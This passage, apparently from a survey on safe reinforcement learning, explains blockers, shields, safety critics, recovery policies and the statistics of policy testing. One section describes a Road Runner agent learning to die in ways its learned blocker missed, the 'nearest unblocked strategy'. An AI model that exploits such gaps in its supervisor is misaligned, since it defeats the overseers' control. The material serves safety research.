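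The blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks. In Pong, it always moved the paddle up. Another technique in the paper makes the agent choose again, with a penalty for each rejected choice, until the blocker accepts one. The agent must always have at least one action available, so the blocker never rejects the action with the lowest score, even if that action is dangerous too. According to *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), *Deep learning of robotic tasks* by Hilleli and El-Yaniv instead uses a classifier that detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy trained on human demonstrations.

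### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose an outcome in each Atari game to count as a catastrophe, since nothing in the games is really catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the player. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches the player's character.

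An agent can avoid all of these catastrophes at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up just before it reaches the forbidden zone, so the human supervisor only had to recognise immediate danger and didn't need to play well. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

Saunders and Sastry supervised training themselves for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but that still means 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

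In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the blocked agents improved faster than agents that received penalties without blocking, and scored much better overall. Frequent blocking could have made the games harder to learn, because it changes the effects of the agent's actions, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

The researchers also tested whether the Pong blocker worked with agents other than the one it had been trained on. They tried agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in these tests, and the agents still mastered the game.

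### Why a penalty alone left the agent unsafe

The comparison agents in these experiments started under the same human supervision. After that, they received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked their unsafe actions. In principle, they could have become safe after a few catastrophes, but they kept causing them in all three games.

The size of the penalty doesn't explain this in Pong or Road Runner. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score an unsupervised agent achieved, so no later success could make up for a catastrophe. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to plus or minus 1, which ruled out a penalty that large.)

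Saunders and colleagues attribute the continuing catastrophes in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes the penalty for entering, but each update still changes the network in ways that affect its behaviour near the zone. Eventually the dangerous action becomes likely again, and the agent has to cause another catastrophe to relearn to avoid it.

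To test this explanation, they counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe, as a proxy for what it would have done without the blocker. They measured this rate with learning on and off, and with the agent either sampling actions from its policy or always choosing the most probable one.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random | 0.012 |
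| On | Most probable | 0.079 |
| Off | Random | 0.003 |
| Off | Most probable | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it was still learning increased the attempts to about one in every 13 episodes, when it should have reduced them if random choices were the cause. Switching learning off reduced the rate to a quarter of its previous level with random choices and to zero without them. This is good evidence for forgetting, at least in Pong. It also fits with the policy's probabilities. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

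The blocker avoids this problem because its network stops changing once it takes over. It therefore has to stay in place while the agent keeps learning, even if the agent seems to have learned to behave safely. The zero in the table suggests that designers could remove the blocker after training ends if they freeze the policy and have it always choose the most probable action, but this result comes from a single simple game.

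### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

Agents trained to play Road Runner often learn a trick that Saunders and colleagues call the Score Exploit. If the character dies at the right moment on the first level, it repeats part of that level. An agent that hasn't mastered the second level earns more points this way than by moving on. A perfect blocker would have prevented the trick, because every death on the first level counted as a catastrophe.

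An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of it, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. In videos, the agent moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That part of the screen looks different from the rest, which the researchers presume is why the blocker failed.

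The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. Retraining the network on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Human errors had evidently contributed to the failure, so a few hours of live supervision weren't enough to produce reliable labels. In a longer run, agents might still have found another way to die that the blocker didn't recognise, as they had already found others against an even earlier blocker.

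The agent needed no information about the blocker for this to happen. Suppose there are 100 ways to die that let the character repeat the level, and the blocker recognises 99 of them. Whenever the agent tries one of the 99, it gets a penalty and becomes less likely to try it again. When it happens to try the last one, it gets extra points and becomes more likely to repeat it. After enough training, nearly every death it attempts is of the kind the blocker misses, so a blocker with a 1% miss rate on a balanced test can miss almost all of them.

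The same process can defeat any imperfect supervisor if the agent earns more reward from actions the supervisor misses, because training to increase reward then also selects for those actions. Safety researchers sometimes call the result the "nearest unblocked strategy".

This makes the perfect results in the other two games less impressive. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong earned no extra points, and shooting the barriers in Space Invaders generally made the game harder, so an agent that got past the blocker would usually have had no reason to do it again. The blocker also stopped the Pong agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone, which was a tougher test. But the danger in Pong depends only on the height of a paddle, so there were few unusual cases for the blocker to miss.

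### How reliable does a blocker have to be?

Even without this kind of selection, a blocker for a long training run has to be extremely reliable. After the Pong agent had learned the game, it still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, which would be about 1,000 attempts over 100 million frames. A blocker that misses one attempt in 1,000 would let through about one catastrophe on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. To have a 95% chance of letting none through, it could miss only about one attempt in 20,000.

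Showing that a blocker is this good would take a lot of data. The Pong blocker learned from 120 labelled catastrophes. Even if it had blocked 120 new ones, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, or 25 catastrophes in 1,000 attempts, by the same 95% calculation as for the delivery van's accident-free trips. Researchers would need about 3,000 new examples without a miss to show that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, and about 60,000 to show that it is below one in 20,000.

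A lower threshold would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms. If the blocker stopped 1% of safe actions, then over 100 million frames it would penalise the agent for about a million safe actions and only 1,000 dangerous ones. The agent might then learn to avoid some useful behaviour.

### How much human time does it take?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person spends supervising, $C$, with a simple formula:

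$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as training examples. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 catastrophes:

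$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because the untrained agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, it had mostly learned not to, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If catastrophes had been that rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. Training a blocker therefore takes much more human labor when the agent rarely attempts catastrophic actions.

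Some dangers also appear only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all those frames would take at least a year. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

The blocker still saves a lot of time when dangers appear early. In the 2018 version of their paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At their labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The 125-hour estimate makes sense if the person judged only every fourth frame, which matches the agent's settings in the longer paper.

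Reducing any term in the formula saves time. A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces $N_{\text{cat}}$, and an agent that seeks out catastrophes while a person is there to block them reduces $\rho$. If one observation in ten had been a catastrophe, for example, labelling for Pong would have taken 16 minutes. An agent that learns the task faster can save time by reaching distant dangers sooner, but it may also stop attempting catastrophes before the blocker has enough examples to learn from.

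The supervisor could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it is about to reach a new one. This requires a program that decides when to call the person back and never misses a new danger. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that in many domains it might not be possible to completely hand supervision over to the blocker. If new situations arise late in training, either a person has to watch throughout or something has to detect those situations and bring the person back. He added that even the safety driver in a self-driving car can find it hard to notice a problem and react in time.

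### Blockers that look ahead

An agent with a model of its environment can predict some dangers without experiencing them. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has been exposed to them. Later researchers have combined learned models with human intervention, as in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019).

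*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model to let the blocker look further ahead. Its method, MBHI, tries to prevent catastrophes that no action can avert at the last moment. For example, if a car approaches a bend too fast, steering and braking may no longer help once it starts to slide, so a blocker that judges only the current action would react too late.

Before each action, MBHI simulates the next few steps using a model learned from experience. Several blockers trained on human decisions check the simulated states for danger. If the simulation leads to a catastrophe, MBHI rejects the current action and uses the model to search for a safer course. In the car example, MBHI would predict the slide while there was still time to slow down.

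Xu and colleagues report that, on several safety tasks, MBHI caused fewer catastrophes and needed less experience to learn than the methods they compared it with.

Looking ahead adds another source of error, because the method can miss a catastrophe if either the model or the blockers are wrong. A model trained without examples of ice may predict that the car will take the bend safely, and the blockers would then have no danger to detect. The agent may also learn to favour actions whose danger the model fails to predict, for the same reason that the Road Runner agent favoured the top of the screen.

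*Parenting* also uses human intervention to block dangerous exploration, but it trains the agent on human preferences between behaviours instead of having it learn by trial and error from a reward. This removes the incentive to find rewarding actions that the supervisor misses, but the method was demonstrated only in a grid world.

### Human takeovers in driving and robotics

Recent work on self-driving cars uses human interventions more to improve the driving policy than to train a permanent blocker. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) describes a system that predicts when a human driver would take over and learns to copy human driving. The system completed about 55% of its routes and achieved a driving score of 35.6, which accounts for both distance completed and infractions.

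The system's results depended heavily on the amount and kind of human data. Its performance dropped significantly when the researchers limited human intervention to 1,500 frames, compared with an average of between 2,000 and 3,000 in the data, possibly because that was too little to predict takeovers correctly. Removing DAgger, a technique that collects human corrections in situations the learner itself has reached, cut the driving score to 12.7. This supports bringing the human supervisor back as the agent's behaviour changes. But the system copies human driving and doesn't learn from rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can gain reward from a supervisor's mistakes.

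Other driving systems do use reinforcement learning. RAIL, the method in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), penalises both safety violations and human takeovers, and trains more often on the situations that led to takeovers. The paper tests it in two driving simulators. TakeVLA, from *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), trains a driving model to anticipate the hazards that made experts take over. It then reconstructs those situations in simulation so that the model can safely practise them by trial and error.

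In robotics, *UniIntervene++* reports a large reduction in human control. Its supervising agent chooses between letting the robot's policy act, steering the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and running a programmed routine for the task. It learns these choices from task rewards, with a small penalty for each use of assistance, rather than by imitating a person's judgments about danger. It sometimes withholds assistance to see how well the policy does alone. These unassisted periods get longer after several successes and shorter after safety failures.

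The researchers tested the method on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, with human corrections | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL, with guidance from one demonstration | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene, with a fixed recovery policy | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

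The researchers suggest that the older UniIntervene needed more human help because its recovery policy stayed fixed while the robot's policy kept changing and failing in new ways. The Road Runner blocker had a similar problem. With UniIntervene++, the robot was still assisted for an average of 56% of training steps, and most of that assistance was automated. The robot's own policy gradually took over. On a ring-moving task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its unassisted success rate rose from zero to 88%.

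These figures measure task success and human effort, and the reported results don't include the number of safety violations. The 0.77% counts only the steps in which a person controlled the robot, but someone had to be ready to take over at any time, mostly because the untrained policy could enter unsafe states early on. The labour formula counts time spent watching, so by that measure the saving is much smaller than it looks.

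It was practical for a person to watch the robot anyway, because it learned quickly. Each task took between 18,000 and 82,000 steps, or 29 to 131 minutes of effective training time. Supervising all of that takes less time than Saunders and Sastry spent labelling Pong.

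## What other supervisors check actions, and what do they guarantee?

The Atari blocker copied a person's judgments about danger. Engineers can also compute a supervisor from a model of the environment, train one on records of failures, or build one around a backup policy such as braking to a halt. A supervisor computed from a model can prevent every violation if the model is correct. Learned supervisors make failures rarer but don't eliminate them, partly because they need failures to learn from. In several of these designs, the agent never learns to act safely without the supervisor, so the supervisor has to stay in place after training.

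### Shields

A shield is a blocker that engineers compute before training from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Temporal logic can express simple rules, such as "the water tank never runs dry", and rules that depend on the past, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

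Known algorithms translate the formula into a safety automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a list of the safe states, and a rule for moving to the next state after each observation and action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also requires that the automaton never return to a safe state after entering an unsafe one, so good behaviour later can't cancel a violation. A second automaton models the environment by listing what might happen after each action, without probabilities. It can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it has to include every outcome that can really occur.

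Suppose a robot moves on a grid with squares A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. F is a staircase, which the robot must never enter. C is wet, so the robot may slide down into F whichever way it tries to move. E is a hot plate, where the robot must not spend more than two consecutive steps. If the robot tries to move into an outer wall, it stays where it is.

The hot-plate rule depends on the past, so the robot's position isn't enough to judge an action. The safety automaton counts the steps on E. The product of this automaton and the grid automaton has two states for E, one for the first step there and one for the second.

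The calculation starts with every state that breaks no rule, which means everything except F and a third step on E. It then removes any state where every action might lead outside the set. C drops out, because each move from C might end in F. All the other states have at least one action that is certain to stay inside the set, so the calculation stops. The states that are left form the winning region, where the shield can keep the robot safe forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to stay in this region:

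| State | Moves that the shield blocks |
|---|---|
| A or D | None |
| B | Right, into the wet square |
| E, first step | Right, onto the stairs |
| E, second step | Right, onto the stairs, and down, which would leave the robot on the hot plate |

A supervisor that looked only one step ahead would let the robot move from B to C, because C itself breaks no rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore add 6 litres before it can close, so their shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The product has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The agent's task was to save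 heating energy, but computing the shield required no information about how energy use depends on the water level.

Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice. If the shield comes before, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions. If it comes after, it replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

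With a correct model, the rule is a hard constraint that holds at every step during and after training, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, according to the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. But this minimum is relative to the model, which has no probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of slipping on C has the same effect on the shield as a certainty, so a rough model can rule out many actions that are nearly always harmless.

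The guarantee holds only if the model is correct. If B is also wet and nobody has recorded it, the shield will let the robot enter B, and the robot may then slide to C and down the stairs. Because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model, the construction also counts any event that the model excludes as a win for the shield. In the simplified version for the tank, all such events lead to a single state where the shield permits every action. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main drawback and argue that it is unavoidable, for much the same reason that the van couldn't judge an unfamiliar bridge.

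Their experiments used two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shielded agent broke no rules and scored as well as the unshielded one. But the grid-world models were exact, and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level from the simulator's internal state, although the agent saw only the screen. The experiments therefore don't test how shields perform with the errors a physical machine would introduce.

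ATACOM also uses a model to filter actions, and model errors of this kind probably caused the remaining violations in its 2026 air hockey experiments. More recent research on shields has moved towards versions that change during use. Some of these are for environments without a model, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers safety rules with parameters.

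### Safety critics

When nobody can write a model, a supervisor can rely on a safety critic, which estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the estimate recursively:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the current state is a failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 1 in a failed state. In any other state, it is the average estimate for the next step, multiplied by a discount factor. The critic is a neural network trained to satisfy this equation on recorded steps. The supervisor blocks any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

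Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an action gives a car a 30% chance of leaving the road three steps later. The estimate is $0.3 \times 0.9^3$, or 0.22, so a supervisor with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the action. If the same risk were five steps away, the estimate would be 0.18 and the supervisor would allow the action. The discount factor helps determine how early the supervisor intervenes. With a factor of 1, the estimate is the probability of ever failing.

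A critic of this kind can't learn from safe episodes alone. If no recorded episode ends in failure, $c_t$ is always 0, and an estimate of zero for every action satisfies the equation, so the supervisor would approve everything. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, accept that an agent has to fail a few times during training if its only information about danger is a signal that it has failed.

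They try to limit those failures by deliberately making the critic overestimate danger, since a missed catastrophe is worse than some lost reward. The work on MICE found that ordinary critics tend to underestimate danger.

During training, their critic learns to satisfy the recursive equation while also raising its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions in the data. These two adjustments roughly cancel when the policy's actions match those in the data, but the estimate stays higher for an action the policy favours and has rarely tried.

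Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy until one has an estimate below the threshold. If none of 100 attempts passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(d - F),$$

where $d$ is the limit on the probability of failure per episode and $F$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and failures in 1% of recent episodes, the threshold is 0.0002. If failures exceed the limit, the threshold becomes negative, and the agent has to take the least dangerous action it can find.

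The policy itself also trains under the limit, with a Lagrange multiplier and a trust region like CPO's. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each update is at most

$$d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is CPO's bound with an added sampling error $\zeta$ and a deduction for $\Delta$, the critic's average overestimate. With the settings used earlier for CPO, the last term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$, the largest change in expected future cost in any one state. To cancel that term, the critic would have to overestimate by an average of 14 times $\epsilon_c$. The formula explains why overestimation helps, but it is unlikely to guarantee much in practice.

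The method was tested on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred when the limit on the failure rate was zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

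### Recovery policies

Drawing another action from the same policy doesn't help if all its likely actions are dangerous. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train two policies. The task policy learns only to maximize reward, while the recovery policy learns to choose actions with the lowest estimated chance of failure. The recovery policy acts only when the task policy proposes an action whose estimated chance of failure is above a threshold.

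The critic needs examples of failures to learn from, so they collected some in advance. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in different parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot arm lifts one block out of a group, they guided the arm to the block and then added random movements to make toppling likely. These are real violations, but they can happen under human supervision and don't require an agent that is succeeding at the task. The critic and the recovery policy train on this data before the agent starts, then continue to learn from its experience.

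On the block-lifting task, the method performed much worse without the data collected in advance. Thananjeyan and colleagues normally used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results. Turning off the updates during training did much less harm than removing the advance data, so that data already contained most of what the supervisor needed.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks, using the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. Their ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to move its tip to a target without touching obstacles, it was about three times as high, with three training runs per method. The ratio alone doesn't show how many violations there were, since 100 successes with 10 violations gives about the same ratio as 1,000 successes with 100. They do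 report fewer violations at a similar success rate, but they prove no safety guarantee.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to avoid the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor. SOOPER, the 2026 method described earlier, makes a similar hand-over and does have a proof, though under strong assumptions about its cautious policy.

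### Comparing an action with the backup policy

A fixed threshold can be counterproductive when every option is dangerous. Suppose a car is skidding. Its backup policy, which brakes, would crash with probability 0.6, and the agent proposes a steering movement that would reduce this to 0.5. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.2 would block the steering movement and brake instead, making a crash more likely.

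Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose a different rule, in a method called SAILR. For each action, the supervisor estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy $\mu$. It subtracts the probability of failure if the backup policy acts immediately:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu).$$

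The backup policy takes over only if this difference, the advantage, exceeds a threshold $\eta$. In the skidding car, the advantage of steering is −0.1, so the agent keeps control.

The designer has to know which states are unsafe and must have a backup policy that is unlikely to fail from the starting state. The backup policy doesn't have to be safe everywhere or earn any reward. With supervision, the probability of failure is at most

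$$Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\sigma$ allows for estimates that are too low. If the estimates are accurate and $\eta$ is zero, the supervised agent is at least as safe as the backup policy. Small errors accumulate over an episode, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each estimate can add 0.2 to the bound.

SAILR also aims to produce a policy that remains safe without the supervisor. In the agent's training data, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1, whereas entering an unsafe state would earn 0 and ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1. The agent therefore does best by avoiding interventions altogether, and a policy that never triggers the supervisor behaves the same after the supervisor is removed.

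This works only if the agent always has a permitted action. If the supervisor would block every action in some state, the agent might still go there, because the rewards it collects on the way can outweigh the penalty at the end. Wagener and colleagues prove that their rule always leaves at least one permitted action in each state, as long as $\eta$ isn't negative and the backup policy uses only actions that are also available to the agent. A backup that the agent can't use itself, such as an external kill switch, needs an extra assumption.

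In practice, training also stops short of the best policy. If the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the modified problem, removing the supervisor adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the bound on the probability of failure. To keep this addition below 0.05, the policy's return would have to be within 0.05 of the best, where the highest possible return is 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. Nobody can normally verify this for a neural network. A larger penalty relaxes the requirement, so with a penalty of 10 the policy could be 0.5 short.

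Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that had to stay inside a narrow region and on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a height range. SAILR led to far fewer violations during training than methods based on constrained optimisation, by orders of magnitude on the half-cheetah. Its final half-cheetah policies performed about as well as CPO's.

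One half-cheetah experiment used a simpler supervisor that predicted the height after the next action and intervened if it was outside a range slightly narrower than the safe range. It allowed no violations during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe when run without it. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the supervisor blocked every action in some states. Policies trained with supervisors that planned several steps ahead were safe on their own.

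### Editing actions

Instead of replacing an action, a supervisor can change it. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, train a pair of neural networks, a design they call SEditor. One network proposes an action $\hat{a}$ to maximise the reward. The other, the safety editor, looks at the state and the proposal and outputs a correction $\Delta a$. If each part of the action lies between $-A$ and $A$, the agent executes

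$$a = \min\big(\max(\hat{a} + 2\Delta a,\ -A),\ A\big).$$

The factor of 2 lets the editor reverse any proposal. If steering runs from −1 for full left to 1 for full right, a correction of −1 changes full right to full left. When the road is clear, the editor can output zero. Most proposals need no change, so this makes its task easier to learn.

The editor learns to reduce the expected future cost without giving up more reward than necessary. Earlier designs measured the size of a correction by how far it moved the action. SEditor measures it by the expected reward lost, and counts the loss as zero if the edited action has a higher expected return than the original. Suppose driving straight at an obstacle has an expected return of 10, braking hard has 4 and steering around it has 9. Braking loses 6 and steering loses 1, so the editor learns to steer if both are equally safe, even if steering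 changes the controls more. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of safety against this loss.

SEditor needs no model, backup policy or data collected in advance, but it learns about danger by breaking the constraint. Yu and colleagues say that it can meet the limit only in the long run. They suggest using it for training in simulation or in places where engineers can prevent damage.

The SEditor experiments covered 12 Safety Gym tasks and two racing tasks, with a target of one violation per 2,000 steps. This target is 50 times stricter than the limit in the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, but it still allows one violation every two 1,000-step episodes on average. SEditor reached violation rates as low as the target, even among dense obstacles, and on some tasks its rate was up to 200 times lower than that of an unconstrained agent with similar rewards. A single policy with a network twice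 the usual size did not match SEditor, so the gain didn't come simply from having more parameters.

### A teacher that resets the agent

Turchetta and colleagues built a supervisor called CISR (curriculum induction for safe reinforcement learning), modeled on how parents might teach a child to ride a bicycle, starting with training wheels, then running alongside, and finally letting the child ride with knee pads. The teacher has a fixed set of interventions, each with its own trigger states and a way to return the agent, or student, to a safe state when it enters one of them.

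Turchetta and colleagues prove that a student can't violate its constraints during training if every path to an unsafe state first passes through a trigger state and the reset always works. In the grid example, the robot can reach the stairs from both C and E, so both have to be trigger squares. The teacher would pull the robot off E every time, so the robot couldn't follow good policies that cross E during training. A shield blocks only some of the moves from E.

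The student must eventually act without the teacher, so each intervention also comes with a limit on how often the student may use it. If the original limit allows 0.05 failures per episode, the teacher could allow an average of 0.04 rescues and 0.01 failures. Even if every rescue would have been a failure without the teacher, the total stays within 0.05, so a student that meets both limits is safe alone. As in SAILR, the guarantee applies only to policies that meet the limits, and training may not find one.

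An intervention that protects a student early in training can slow its progress later, as training wheels do for a child, so CISR learns what order to use interventions in. A teacher tries a sequence of interventions on one student, measures how well that student performs at the end, and tries an improved sequence on a new one. The teacher doesn't need to know the student's reward, how to do the task or exactly how the environment works, though whoever designs the resets needs some local knowledge of the environment. Training several students is expensive with physical machines, so Turchetta and colleagues suggest learning the sequence in simulation first.

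In two test environments, students with a learned sequence earned rewards comparable to or better than those of students without one. Even when the interventions couldn't guarantee complete safety, training was three orders of magnitude safer than with existing methods.

### What intervention does to learning

An agent learns by connecting its actions with their results, and an intervention breaks that connection. If the agent proposes to accelerate into a bend and a supervisor brakes, the data could record either action, along with either the environment's reward or a penalty. Supervisor designs differ in these choices, which affect whether the agent will be safe without supervision.

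| Design | What the agent learns from an intervention | Is the supervisor needed after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that replaces actions | A penalty for the proposed action, or the reward that the replacement earned | Yes |
| Conservative safety critic | The result of the action it finally took | Less so, because the policy also trains under the limit |
| Recovery policy | The result of the recovery action, recorded under the proposed action | Yes |
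| SAILR | The end of the episode and a reward of −1 | No, if training comes close enough to the best policy |
| SEditor | The result of the edited action | Yes |
| Curriculum teacher | No reward, and one rescue counted against a limit | No, if the policy meets the teacher's limits |

Recording the result under the proposed action in effect puts the agent in a different environment, where proposing to accelerate leads to gentle braking. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this essential, because when they recorded the recovery action instead, the task policy never learned what its own proposals led to and rarely completed the block-lifting task. But the altered environment is much less dangerous than the real one, so a policy that does very well there may drive straight into the bend when the recovery policy is absent.

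An agent penalized for each blocked action, as in the Atari experiments, may still learn a policy that includes unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place with or without the penalty. In their larger grid world, only the agent that received no penalties and could rank three actions found the shortest path, so a penalty can hurt performance even when the shield is perfect.

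A supervisor that keeps changing makes the agent's task harder, because the effect of the same proposed action changes too. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that normally converge on the best policy still do so with a shield, but their argument holds only if the shield is fixed and the agent can observe its state. Learned critics and editors don't meet these conditions. Yu and colleagues point out that even a policy already trained to maximise reward would have to keep learning alongside their editor.

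False alarms reduce the return by keeping the agent away from harmless actions. Wagener and colleagues show that, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1, SAILR's policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most 101 times the probability that the supervisor would have overridden the best safe policy, plus the shortfall from imperfect training. The loss from interventions is therefore at most about 1 out of a possible 100 if that probability is 1%, and at most about half the maximum return if it is 50%. In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, stricter limits similarly led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

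A learned critic's false alarms can also be self-perpetuating. If the critic wrongly rates an action as dangerous, the agent doesn't take it and collects no evidence that it is safe. The estimate may improve if the agent tries similar actions, but this is less likely if the critic is designed to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar actions.

Intervention can also speed up learning. The shielded agents on the grids, in the car and at the water tank learned faster than the unshielded ones. In the ranked version, the agent also learned from each blocked action. If a failure would end the episode, preventing it leaves more time for practice. On a physical robot, preventing failures also saves the time needed to clean up after them, such as when the robot spills milk.

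## Can a supervisor tell whether a whole policy is unsafe?

A blocker judges one action at a time, but a supervisor that judges a whole policy has to estimate how often the policy will break its constraints, including in situations nobody has tried. Ordinary testing estimates this rate well only when failures are common, because a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes will pass most tests. Deliberately searching for failures can find them thousands of times faster, but only if they resemble failures the supervisor already has on record.

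### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy has a probability $p$ of failing in an episode, averaged over all the situations it will meet. If the episodes are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

which drops to 5% when $np$ is about 3. This is the reason for the $3/n$ rule used earlier for the delivery van's clean trips. For a whole policy, 3,000 clean episodes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, and a policy at that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million episodes.

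Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to drive the car about 300 million miles without a crash.

Simulated tests are cheaper, but they can also miss rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The trained robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If they had tested it for another 300,000 episodes, they would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

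The calculation also assumes that the test situations match those in deployment and that the policy doesn't change afterwards. Every training update produces a new policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training and found that reliability both rose and fell, so the last version wasn't necessarily a good choice.

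### Testing many candidates

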